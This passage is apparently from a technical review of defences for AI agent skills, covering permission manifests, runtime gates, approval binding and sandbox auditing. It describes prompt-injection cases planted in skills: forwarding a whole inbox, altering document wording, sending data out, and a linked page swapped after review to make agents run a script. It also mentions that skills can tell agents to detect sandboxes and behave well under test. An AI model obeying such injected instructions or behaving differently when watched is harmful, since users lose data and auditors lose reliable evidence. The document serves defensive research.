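6. Shell commands get an extra check, because one command can read files, install packages and contact websites. A separate language-model agent with read-only access examines the command and any project scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks each of these in turn, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

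Suppose csv-report had a manifest that allowed fetching web pages but not submitting data to them. After the May edit, SkillGuard would find no entry for submitting the sample rows and would stop the agent. If a Python script submitted the rows instead, the result would depend on whether the language model detected the submission in the script. If the author had updated the manifest along with the instructions, the new entry would have allowed the submission.

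### What SkillGuard stopped

Pan and colleagues took 50 test cases from Skill-Inject, a public benchmark that adds a harmful instruction to a genuine skill. A contextual injection reads like a plausible part of the skill's work, while an obvious one is undisguised.

Two of the paper's authors wrote the manifests. They worked independently, basing the manifests on the original, harmless skills, which they could also run, and then settled their differences. The manifests had 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill. The tests therefore used careful declarations by people who knew the format and had nothing to hide, whereas most published skills declare no permissions.

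The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful instruction, without and with SkillGuard. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the outcomes.

| Client and model | Contextual injections | Obvious injections |
| - | - | - |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |
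| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% |

SkillGuard helped in every combination, but harmful runs remained common. Successful contextual attacks fell from 53 to 31, and successful obvious ones fell from 55 to 27. Claude Code's figures are low partly because, with this small model, it often failed to finish complicated work of any kind.

Pan and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on the protection SkillGuard gives, because the tests automatically approved every request that a manifest declared, and a real user might have refused some. The bound may not hold, though. SkillGuard blocked undeclared actions outright in the tests, but one passage of the design has it ask the user about them, and some users would approve them.

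The agents completed the legitimate task in 87.1 per cent of runs without SkillGuard and 80.6 per cent with it. The whole decrease was in Codex, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it. Pan and colleagues call the decrease slight, but a Codex user would lose about one task in five. They suggest that the manifests may have lacked permissions that the work needed. If so, even two careful people with the skill in front of them couldn't list every permission it needed. All of these runs contained a contextual injection, so they don't show how SkillGuard affects a skill with nothing harmful in it.

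On average, SkillGuard used 24.7 per cent more tokens. Its effect on speed depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Codex kept making new plans, and its average run rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code tended to give up, so its runs got shorter.

The attacks that still succeeded are more informative than the averages. In one, an altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending an ordinary email, and the manifest rightly included them. In another, a skill for editing Word documents told the agent to replace politically sensitive words. This required only reading and writing the document, which the skill must also do for ordinary edits.

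A more complete manifest wouldn't have helped in either case. The actions were wrong because the user hadn't asked for them, and a list of capabilities doesn't include what the user requested. Pan and colleagues propose that manifests should also name the websites a skill may contact. This would stop data going to an unfamiliar site, but the forwarded emails would presumably leave through the same email service as legitimate ones.

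### Limits that depend on the task

Forwarding the whole inbox would be correct if the user were moving to a new email account. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore define over-privilege for one action and one request together. In simplified notation, an action a is over-privileged under a request p when

Sensitive(a) and (not Authorised(a, p) or Unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorised if its operation, data, destination and side effects all fall within what the user asked for. An action is unnecessary if the agent can skip it and still carry out the core steps and reach the user's goal.

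One of their examples is `repo-assistant`, a skill that analyses a code repository and then sends its report to an outside address. If the user asks for an analysis and wants the report synchronised, sending it is both authorised and necessary. If the user asks only for a local summary of risky changes, sending it is neither. The skill, the action and the address are the same in both cases, so any permission list written in advance would either allow sending when the user wants only a local summary or block it when the user wants the report synchronised.

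Wu and colleagues built a program on this definition, SkillScope, which analyses a skill before anyone uses it. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts and flags those that look doubtful given the skill's stated purpose. A language model then writes user requests that would lead to each doubtful action. For each request, SkillScope runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as written and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

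SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a human-labelled set of 200, and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 published skills, and it confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or nearly one in ten. They checked a sample of 300 of these by hand and found that about 94 per cent had been flagged correctly. Of the 6,590 skills, 5,092 had over-privileged actions only in their prose instructions, so a scan of the code alone would have missed them.

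SkillScope also wrote 16,743 user requests for these tests, and 42 per cent of them triggered an over-privileged action. It wrote requests only for the parts of a skill that lead to a doubtful action, so this isn't the rate users would see in practice.

The test for necessity is also limited because it takes the skill's method as given. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent can often reach the same goal by routes that need different permissions. For example, it can process records on the user's machine or send them to a hosted service. If a skill supports only the hosted route, removing the upload breaks the task, so the test counts the upload as necessary. SkillScope could still flag the upload as unauthorised, but that depends on how the language model interprets a request that probably doesn't mention hosting.

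After finding an over-privileged action, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action runs only under a stated condition, such as "if the user asks to synchronise the report". In the 95 skills it had correctly flagged, this cut the cases of over-privilege from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation. SkillScope seems to have drawn the conditions from the same requests that Wu and colleagues then used to test them, so new requests might produce worse results. Rewriting also changes the skill's content hash, so any signature on the original no longer matches the rewritten skill.

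For an auditor, the more serious weakness is that SkillScope writes the condition into SKILL.md as a sentence, and no program stops a model that doesn't follow it. SkillScope uses a sentence because users can phrase the same request in many ways, and a fixed rule in code would miss some of them. This improves the instructions, but the model still decides during each run whether the condition applies.

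### Whether models respect a written limit

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to the least privilege a task needs. They wrote 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and assigned each skill and tool one of five privilege levels, which the models couldn't see. Many requests had both a narrow solution and a broader one that took less effort. For example, a model might choose between a tool that needs exact file names and one that acts on a whole folder.

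In one task, the model read short descriptions of 20 skills and picked one for the user's request. In the other, it read the full text of a skill, which said what was and wasn't permitted, and chose from all the tools in the skill's domain. A choice failed if it was too broad or if the model gave no usable answer. The last two columns divide the tool results by type of request.

| Model | Failed at choosing a skill | Failed at choosing tools | Tools, clear requests | Tools, requests near the skill's limits |
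| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.4% | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 66.6% | 41.3% | 96.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the ten models at choosing skills, but it still failed on more than a third of requests. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 did worse on both tasks than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

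The figures for tools probably exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if it included any tool outside the reference solution, so a harmless extra read tool could count as a failure. The models only named tools without using them, and nobody told them to prefer the narrowest option. The benchmark also contains many requests designed to make the broad option tempting.

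Choosing a skill is the fairer test because, apart from the few cases with no usable answer, a failure means the model picked a skill with a higher privilege level than the request needed. On clear requests, failure rates ranged from 3.3 to 16.7 per cent. When the wording suggested a wider scope than the user needed, every model failed at least 75 per cent of the time. Models can evidently pick the narrow option when the request makes the needed scope clear, but many real requests do not make it clear.

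Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, and that a program outside the model has to enforce them. Han and colleagues found that agents obeyed at most about 72 per cent of a skill's prohibitions, which supports this conclusion. Their finding also casts doubt on SkillScope's repairs, which depend on the model obeying a condition in SKILL.md.

### Checking each send against the task

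An enforced limit that fits the task must be based on what the user asked for, and the check must not rely on a model's judgement during the run. None of these systems meets both requirements. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RUNTIMETICKETS*, try to meet both for data that leaves the user's machine.

They start by criticizing checks on tool calls, including SkillGuard's. When a script sends a file, a monitor of tool calls detects the command that started the script, but not the transmission, its recipient or its contents. Even if the monitor detects that the script uses the network, the permission "may send data" covers both the user's report and the user's passwords, whoever receives them.

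The RuntimeTickets system creates a short set of conditions, called a ticket, for each task and skill. Whoever runs the agent first states what the task should deliver and which addresses the agent may ever contact. A language model then proposes a ticket based on this statement and the skill's instructions. The system accepts the ticket only if it stays within the permitted addresses, so text planted in a skill can't widen the agent's access. Once accepted, the ticket stays fixed for the run.

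All network traffic passes through a gate, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it. For each transmission e, the gate checks three conditions:

- recipient(e) = s, where s is the task's intended recipient
- valid(object(e)), meaning that the contents pass a test for the expected kind of file
- sent so far + amount(e) ≤ L, where L is the amount that the task calls for

Suppose a user asks the agent to run csv-report and upload the finished report to a manager's server. Then s is that server, the test accepts only a report in the right format, and L is 1. The sample rows in the May version would fail because they go to the column-code page, which isn't the recipient. If another skill tried to send a password file to the manager's server, the file would fail the test even though the address was right. The user would presumably also have to permit the column-code page and PyPI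 so that the agent could look up codes and install `pandas`.

Gao and colleagues compared RuntimeTickets with no check and with an allow-list, which permits the same addresses for every task. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless skills from published collections in two open-source clients, each with two models. A smaller test in Claude Code also included SkillGuard.

| Test | Defence | Attack runs in which a harmful send got through | Harmless runs blocked |
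| - | - | - | - |
| Two open-source clients | None | 27.5% | 0% |
| | Allow-list | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| | RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | None | 33.3% | 0% |
| | Allow-list | 11.1% | 0% |
| | SkillGuard | 22.2% | 0% |
| | RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |

The rates without any defence are well below 100 per cent because the agents often didn't attempt the harmful send. The systems differed on attacks that sent data to the task's own recipient. The allow-list let these through in 31.3 per cent of runs because the address was permitted, while RuntimeTickets blocked them all.

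These zeros come from few runs. The allow-list blocked two harmless runs, or 5.7 per cent, which implies a total of only about 35. RuntimeTickets could be blocking up to 9.2 per cent of harmless runs, according to the researchers' 95 per cent interval. The Claude Code percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which would fit a test with nine attack runs for each defence. If so, two attacks got through with SkillGuard and three with no defence.

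The manifests also make the comparison with SkillGuard less direct. Pan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand from the harmless skills, whereas here SkillGuard's generator wrote them, using the same model that drove the agent. SkillGuard's log shows that it classed the commands that sent the data as shell execution and allowed them. This supports the criticism that it ignored where the data was going, but hand-written manifests might have stopped some of the sends.

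In other respects, the test conditions favoured RuntimeTickets. The legitimate deliveries were unencrypted, so the gate could check their contents. Most real services use encryption, and the gate holds back any transmission it can't read, so an ordinary encrypted upload would stall until somebody approved it or gave the gate a way to read it. The gate also checks only what leaves the machine. It wouldn't detect a skill deleting local files, and it would pass a Word document with altered wording unless the content check covered the words as well as the format.

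The researchers also settled the hardest part of the problem before the language model began. For every task, they stated the recipient, the test for valid contents and the permitted amount. The model then had to turn these into conditions and cite the lines of the skill that each condition corresponded to. A user who types "summarise this file and send it to Anna" has supplied none of this in a form that a gate can apply. A person or program has to decide which address is Anna's and what counts as a summary, and the gate will enforce those decisions exactly, even if they are wrong.

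## What can change between the audit and the action

Suppose the security team that approved csv-report in March never installs an update. In November the folder still has the hash 91f3e0…, and a signature made in March would still verify. Yet the agent can now do things nobody on the team reviewed, because other people can change `pandas`, `house-style` and the column-code page.

The usual process does not prompt users to review a skill again. Pandey and colleagues point out that installation asks the user to approve only the copying of the folder. After that, the skill can direct the agent without confirmation of each action.

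### Changes outside an unchanged folder

csv-report's instructions name no version of `pandas`, so a machine set up in November may get a release that didn't exist in March. Attackers can exploit this delay. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved for future attacks. A reviewer who looked up one of those names today would find nothing harmful in the package.

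The maintainers of `house-style` can also rewrite its instructions, and small edits to a skill have measurable effects. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that 55 per cent of the revisions changed a rule or procedure. It then tested 16 open-weight models on requests to which a newly added rule applied. The share of answers that followed the rule was 41 percentage points higher with the new text than with the old. One revised skill, for organising notes, included an instruction to read a particular index file. With the new version, 43 of 80 answers mentioned the file, compared with none of 80 with the old version. When agents decided for themselves whether to open the skill, about half of the effect remained.

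Linked pages often disappear or change. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often, though it covers web pages cited as sources rather than pages linked from skills. By status code alone, 11.8 per cent of the cited addresses were dead. When the researchers also counted error pages, substitutes and placeholders returned with a success code, the share that no longer served the cited content rose to 16.0 per cent. An auditor who checks only the status codes of a skill's links would miss these additional pages.

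Regular tests can catch some changes to remote services. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a skill marketplace that tests web services every six hours and compares the structure of each reply with the documented structure. This catches a missing field or a changed data type, but it wouldn't catch a service that started keeping a copy of the user's data while still returning the same fields.

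The agent can also edit the skill folder. A class exercise in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses a scanner that looks for instructions to append text to SKILL.md. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that a skill stays fixed for the session once the client has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person must decide whether to allow it, and the client logs the decision with the hashes from before and after. The edited skill then needs a new review before the next session. This rule protects the text of csv-report but doesn't cover new releases of `pandas`.

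Freezing every part of a skill could leave it out of date. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that a skill describing a piece of software can become wrong when the software changes, possibly without an error message.

### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a change of this kind could get past a review. It published a skill advertised as building web pages with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), a popular skill marketplace accepted the skill after a few days, and every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe.

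The reviewers and scanners saw a folder with no harmful code and a link to setup documentation. AIR controlled the linked site, which at first led to the design tool's genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

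AIR changed the page and did not need to change the skill, so a folder hash taken during the review would still have matched. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found that the skill's main file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. This is the firm's own count, and nobody has confirmed it independently. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to AIR. The same caution applies to AIR's estimate, reported by SiliconANGLE, that more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI take instructions from unverified outside sources. AIR sells a product to protect companies from such add-ons, so it benefits when the numbers are large.

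There is better evidence for the method than for the numbers. The Hacker News notes that another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. It also notes that Anthropic had already warned in its documentation about skills that fetch outside pages, since those pages can change after a review.

### What exactly did the user approve?

Zhu and Wang designed ClosureBound, a system that compares what a user approved with what is about to act. A skill's closure is the skill together with everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Each approval covers one exact closure, so a new version of any part that could affect the action needs a new approval.

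Their main example is a skill called `invoice-pay`. A user approves one payment to a vendor through version 1.3 of the skill. At that time, `invoice-pay` uses version 2.1 of a helper skill, `bank-wire`, version 4.0 of a package, `iban`, and a particular edition of a bank's payment service. Nobody has pinned the helper, and it moves to version 2.2 before the payment goes out. The new version contacts an analytics service and changes the payment's recipient.

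The table applies Zhu and Wang's four identities of a skill to this case.

| Identity | When the user approved | After the helper's update |
| - | - | - |
| Discovery: metadata | Name and description of `invoice-pay` | Unchanged |
| Distribution: files and signatures | Signed folder, version 1.3 | Unchanged |
| Resolved capability: all parts of the run | `bank-wire` 2.1, `iban` 4.0 and the bank's service | `bank-wire` 2.2, and an analytics service as well |
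| Effect: result in the outside world | One payment to the vendor | One payment to somebody else |

A signature covers only the distribution row, so it would verify both before and after the update. A lockfile could have kept the helper at 2.1, but only if the client still followed the lockfile when loading the helper.

In Zhu and Wang's second version of the example, every component stays the same, but the agent makes the payment through a command-line program instead of the payment tool. The user's rules don't classify the command as a payment. Checking the components' identity can't detect this change, so ClosureBound also has to examine the action itself.

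### Checking again just before the action

ClosureBound starts with a graph of the closure, in which each component has a type, such as skill, file, package, tool, model or service, and each link has a type, such as "reads", "imports" or "invokes". For every component, it hashes a record of the type, location, exact version and contents. For every link, it hashes the type and the components at both ends. It then sorts these hashes and hashes the whole list to get a single value for the graph. It includes components that refer to each other in a circle, such as `csv-report` and `house-style`, in the calculation as a group.

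Sorting the components keeps the result from depending on the order in which the program found them. Including the links matters because two skills can have the same inventory but different risks. One might call a package only through a helper that runs in an isolated environment, while the other calls it directly.

The user's approval contains this hash and a ceiling, which is the set of effects the task is allowed to have. For `invoice-pay`, the ceiling would be one payment to one vendor, up to a stated amount. ClosureBound derives the ceiling from the user's task and the organisation's policy before it processes the skill's dependencies. A skill's manifest can narrow the ceiling but cannot widen it.

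Just before the action takes effect, ClosureBound works out the graph again and applies a test that, in simplified form, is

allow(e) only if H(G₁) = H(G₀) and e ∈ A

where e is the action about to happen, G₀ the graph that the user approved, G₁ the graph at this moment, H the hash function and A the ceiling. The approval must also be unexpired and unused.

The two conditions catch different changes. If `bank-wire` 2.2 contacted the analytics service but didn't change the recipient, the payment would still be within the ceiling, and only the changed hash would stop it. If nothing had been updated but a forged invoice led the agent to try to pay a stranger, the hash would match and the ceiling would stop the payment.

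To apply the ceiling, ClosureBound must describe each action in a standard form, with details such as the recipient and amount. A trusted program called an adapter produces this description from a payment tool call, a web browser form or a shell command. If the adapter can't determine how much a shell command will pay or to whom, ClosureBound refuses the command or confines it to an environment where even the worst outcome would be acceptable.

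The ceiling applies to complete combinations of purpose, recipient and amount. Suppose one approval allows a payment of $500 to vendor A and another allows a refund of $50 to customer B. If the system checked purposes, recipients and amounts against separate lists, an agent could pay customer B $500, because each value would be on its list. ClosureBound would block that payment because nobody approved the combination.

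When the hash differs, the user gets a list of what changed and can give a new approval. The old approval remains unchanged and can't be extended to the new version. If the payment goes out but the bank's reply is lost, ClosureBound records the outcome as unknown and doesn't treat a retry as safe, since it might pay the vendor twice.

Zhu and Wang cite two systems that each cover part of this. One checks whether the loaded skill is the one that somebody audited, and the other rechecks permission just before a lasting effect. Zhu and Wang add a single check that ties the exact closure to the exact effect. It establishes consistency rather than safety, so a helper that was malicious from the start could still pass.

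### What has to be true for this to work

Zhu and Wang prove that an approval can't carry over to a changed closure, but the proof depends on several assumptions.

The graph has to include every component that could influence a protected action. If a component is missing, changes to it don't affect the hash. Skills make this difficult because their instructions are free prose and their scripts can choose an address while they run. The column-code page is visible in the text of csv-report, but a page it links to might not be. ClosureBound is supposed to refuse when it identifies something as unresolved, but this doesn't help with a dependency it hasn't detected. An organisation can avoid the problem by running the skill in a container, an isolated package of software with fixed contents, and treating the whole container as one component.

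Every protected effect also has to pass through an adapter that describes it correctly. An agent with a shell and a browser can send a message or change a file in many ways, and one unguarded route is enough to avoid the check. Somebody has to write, review and maintain an adapter for each route. For commands whose effects are hard to predict, Zhu and Wang suggest a broad ceiling, such as permission to write anywhere in one folder and contact a fixed set of websites. That would let csv-report run its Python script, but it would also let a harmful script do anything within the same bounds.

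Finally, the information about current versions must be accurate, up to date and from a source other than the skill. A package index can supply a file's hash. A remote service is harder to check, because many services reveal only their address and the format of their requests and replies, not which program is running. If the bank replaced its software and kept the same format, ClosureBound would not detect the change. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and say that a high-risk task should require independent evidence of the deployed program, a restricted contract with the service or confirmation by a person.

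Conditions can also change in the short interval between the check and the action. A local database can prevent this by doing both in one step. A remote bank would have to accept a single-use token tied to that exact payment and reject anything else. If the bank doesn't do this, ClosureBound can decide whether to send the request but can't guarantee that the approved conditions still hold when the bank acts on it.

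An organisation can require weaker evidence for less risky work. In Zhu and Wang's example, a task that only reads documentation might need only a service's address and the current edition of its format. Reading AIR's setup page would look like this kind of task, so the agent could read the replaced page without a new approval. Any protection would then have to come from the ceiling when the agent tried to run the script.

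### How much testing supports it

Zhu and Wang tested a small reference program on 40 invented cases. Eight were harmless and 32 were unsafe, with changes such as an updated helper, a redeployed service, a different recipient or an approval used twice. They also ran versions of the program with some checks removed.

| What the program checks | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
| - | - |
| Metadata or a manifest only | 32 |
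| The skill's own folder | 26 |
| The whole closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The action, just before it takes effect | 16 |
| The closure and the action, in advance only | 8 |
| ClosureBound: both, repeated just before the action | 0 |

None of the versions blocked a harmless case. The table shows that the checks aren't redundant, but it doesn't measure how well each approach would work against real attacks, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and the program together and chose cases to expose each missing check.

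Zhu and Wang also searched a simplified model of the system for any sequence of events that would break its safety rules. The model had two versions of the closure, two editions of a service, two ceilings and two routes to the same effect, along with forged and revoked approvals. The search covered all 84,608 reachable states and found no violation. They then made six variants of the model, each with one mechanism weakened, and the search found a violation in every variant. These results are good evidence that the logic is consistent, but real package managers and remote services have many more states than the model.

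An audit of 549 public skills found that few name all their files in SKILL.md and none has a `dependencies` field, so an auditor can't identify every file a skill depends on from the main file alone. It also found 67 skills, all in OpenAI's repository, that link to files elsewhere in the repository, outside the skill's own folder. Someone could edit one of those files without changing the folder's hash. The audit counted files and links without running any skills, so it can't show which files an agent would use.

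None of these tests used a language model. The program worked on prepared records and didn't connect to a real client, package index, MCP server or browser. It only simulated the final step, which combines the check with the action. RuntimeTickets has a narrower purpose, but its developers tested it with agents that could behave unexpectedly. Zhu and Wang haven't released their code, so other researchers would have to rebuild ClosureBound to repeat the results.

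### The cost of asking again

A full check took about 0.12 milliseconds on one computer, not counting the time to look up current versions over a network, which would probably take much longer. Approving changes takes people more time than running the check.

ClosureBound blocks a protected action when any component that could affect it lacks a fixed version, so many skills couldn't get a first approval until someone pinned all of those components. csv-report would fail because `pandas` has no fixed version, and most skills with dependencies would presumably fail too, since very few pin them all.

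After that, the number of new approvals depends on the size of the closure. csv-report and its dependencies total eight components. If each changed once a year, on different dates, the team would have eight changes a year to approve. At the same rate, `windows-95-web-designer`, the skill with 1,938 components, would produce more than five a day. Some of those components might not affect any protected action, but finding out which ones takes work.

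Pinning lets a team review several updates together, and the history of skills suggests that this would save a lot of effort. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 83.1 per cent of successive changes came within a week of each other. Of these skills, 58.5 per cent had changed fewer than five times and only 4 per cent more than 20 times. The study left out skills with three or fewer commits, so the typical skill probably changes even less. However, 86.9 per cent of the most frequently changed skills included extra documents, scripts or other files, which make each review longer.

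Operators can change web pages and remote services at any time, and pinning cannot delay those changes. If ClosureBound had included AIR's page in the graph with a hash of its contents, it would have stopped the next protected action after the contents were replaced. It would also have stopped the action after a spelling correction on a legitimate documentation page. A person who gets several such approval requests a day will probably start approving them without reading the list of changes, and the check will then provide very little protection.

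Blocking an update until somebody approves it also delays security fixes. It is hard to say how much this reduces protection. Huang and colleagues examined 876 changes meant to improve a skill's security. Cisco's scanner gave fewer serious warnings after 15.2 per cent of them, and Snyk's after 10.8 per cent. For most of the changes, the number of serious warnings stayed the same. Since the AIR case shows how much scanners can miss, some of these changes may have fixed problems that neither scanner could detect.

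Zhu and Wang suggest reusing approvals for unchanged parts of the graph and letting an organisation approve a range of versions in advance. Approving ranges would save the most work, but it brings back part of the original risk. An organisation that approved every 2.x release of `bank-wire` would have accepted version 2.2 before anyone had read it. Zhu and Wang therefore require each new release in the range to also meet a trusted description of what the helper may do. Someone would have to write that description and make it specific enough to exclude an unexpected call to an analytics service.

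## Testing a skill and recording its runs

Watching csv-report work makes it easier to describe what it may do. An auditor can do this before installation with a sandbox run, which executes the skill in an isolated environment and records its actions. Once people use the skill for real work, the client can record each run.

Scanners that only read a skill's files before installation often miss disguised malicious skills, as *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) found in tests of eight scanners. Running a skill in a sandbox also gives the auditor evidence of how it behaves, but only on the tasks tested.

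### Choosing the tasks

A test of csv-report could easily miss the change its author made in May, because the agent sends sample rows to the web page only when it finds a column code it doesn't recognise. If the test file has columns called `date` and `price`, the agent has no reason to open the page, and the run looks harmless.

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a system, RSA, that fits the test tasks to the skill. A language model first writes a risk profile of the skill, covering its apparent purpose, the tools it probably uses, the sensitive data it might reach and any known attack patterns it resembles. RSA then generates tasks from this profile, each with an ordinary user request, a list of files and accounts to set up in the sandbox, and limits on things like running time and network access. For a skill that organises files, RSA might put a fake login file among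 the documents and ask the agent to tidy the folder.

RSA runs each task in the client OpenClaw with no other skill enabled. A run that fails because of a missing file could be mistaken for a harmless one, so a language model repairs the set-up and retries, up to a fixed number of times. If the skill needs an outside application such as Gmail, the sandbox supplies a fake version that records what the agent tries to do with it.

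The resulting record, or trace, contains the conversation, every tool call with its result, the files read and written, network requests, changes to the agent's memory, errors and refusals. A language model reads the trace and chooses one of four verdicts, citing the events that support it:

- Benign executed: the agent finished the task with no harmful side effects.
- Harmful blocked: the trace reveals harmful behaviour, but the agent refused to carry it out.
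- Harmful executed: the agent did something harmful.
- Uncertain: the trace is incomplete or doesn't support a verdict.

One test skill, `report-brief-sync`, was presented as a tool for tidying report notes. The agent read its helper script and found code that could send the agent's login details to an outside server. The agent refused to run the script, so no data left the sandbox. RSA based its verdict, "harmful blocked", on the code the agent had read rather than on the skill's behavior.

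### How accurate the verdicts are

Lan and Xiao tested RSA on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills and compared it with six scanners that read a skill's files without running them. The table includes the best of the six scanners and a variant of that scanner that uses a language model.

| Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | Accuracy |
| - | - | - | - |
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |
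| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |

At these rates, a larger share of RSA's alarms would be false in a registry, where far fewer than half of the skills are malicious. Pandey and colleagues classed 5.4 per cent of their listings as malicious or suspicious. If 5 per cent of a registry's skills were malicious, RSA would produce 44 correct alarms and 76 false ones for every 1,000 skills. A person would have to read all 120 flagged skills, which is still much less work than reading 1,000.

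Lan and Xiao also revised 20 malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the versions that file scanners rated least suspicious. RSA detected 19 or 20 of the skills in each round. The test doesn't show how well RSA would do against an attacker who could see RSA's verdicts and revise the skill to avoid detection.

### Following the data

SkillDetonate, the testing tool in *Cloak and Detonate*, bases its verdict on what the operating system records, not on a language model's judgment. An agent runs the skill in a Linux sandbox. When the agent tries to open a sensitive file, such as a key for logging in to a server, the sandbox returns a numbered marker instead of the contents. SkillDetonate then tracks the marker. If a program reads marked data and writes a new file, SkillDetonate treats the new file as marked too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data.

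SkillDetonate flags a skill as malicious if marked data reaches an address outside an approved list, or if the skill writes outside approved folders or installs or runs programs from untrusted sources. If a skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent so that the test covers them too.

The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network, and without the markers SkillDetonate flagged 16 per cent of harmless skills instead of 2 per cent. The 2 per cent amounts to three false alarms in 150 tests, apparently of 50 skills in three forms each.

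SkillDetonate detected 96.7 per cent of synthetic attacks and 87.3 per cent of real malicious skills, averaged over original and disguised versions. The real skills were the 622 in a collection of 703 whose harmful effect the researchers could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. An auditor using this method couldn't test the other 81 either, and counting them as misses would lower the rate to about 77 per cent. The researchers nevertheless regard 87.3 per cent as a lower bound, because they left those skills out for engineering reasons.

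Reading the files is still worthwhile. Cisco's file scanner detected 98.6 per cent of the real skills in their original form, and SkillDetonate detected 87.6 per cent. Cisco's scanner was also faster, taking about 21 seconds per skill compared with two and a half minutes for SkillDetonate. However, its detection rate fell to about 10 per cent on the disguised versions, while SkillDetonate's hardly changed.

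Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read a harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. RSA could count the same event as a detection, under "harmful blocked". Other misses came from attacks that needed a working server or an account that the sandbox didn't have. A malicious skill can also contain instructions for the agent to check whether it is running in a sandbox and to behave well if it is.

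SkillDetonate would probably miss the May change to csv-report. Its sandbox reports an ordinary file outside the skill's folder as missing, so the agent would have no table to summarise. If the tester listed the table as sensitive, the agent would see a marker instead of the column codes and have no reason to look them up. If the tester put the table inside the skill's folder, the agent could read it, but the data would carry no marker and sending it would break neither rule. SkillDetonate can detect the theft of passwords and keys, but it may not detect a skill that overshares the data a user is working on.

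More kinds of evidence don't always give better verdicts. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested 16 agent tools, half of them malicious, adding evidence in stages. A log of operating-system calls can reveal a network connection without showing whether it is an ordinary request or a theft, so the study also recorded the effects of mock runs. With descriptions, system calls and mock runs, its logic-based rules reached 88 per cent accuracy. Adding source-code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to block more harmless tools. The study tested individual tools rather than skills, and with only 16 of them, one different verdict changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

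### What one session leaves out

Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 listings in a sandbox, whether or not the listings looked suspicious. The table compares what the listings' folders could lead an agent to do with what the sandbox recorded.

| Action | Listings with evidence in the folder | Listings where the sandbox recorded it |
| - | - | - |
| Running shell commands | about 50% | 518 (8.2%) |
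| Sending data over the network | 31% | 286 (4.5%) |
| Reading credentials | 13% | 344 (5.5%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (40.8%) |

Half of the listings could reach a shell, but the sandbox recorded only about one in twelve using one. Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a single session takes only a few of the paths through a skill. Some paths may never come up in a test. Several skills included a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but the agent never ran it because none of the skill's other files mentioned it.

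The sandbox and the analysis of the files also often flagged different listings. Together they flagged 336 listings as threats, but both flagged only 11. For the broader category of risk, which includes harmless skills with extensive access, they agreed on 978 of 3,339 listings. Some of this disagreement is expected, because an unpinned package is visible in the text even if the agent never installs it, while some data transfers are visible only when they happen. The sandbox's threat flags were also less trustworthy, since they fell into three patterns, two of which Pandey and colleagues already knew to cause false positives.

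### Whether the skill caused the action

The last row of the table shows that the agent wrote files for 41 per cent of listings, although only 31 per cent had any sign of file writing in their folders. Some of the writing may have come from the agent's usual behaviour rather than from the skills.

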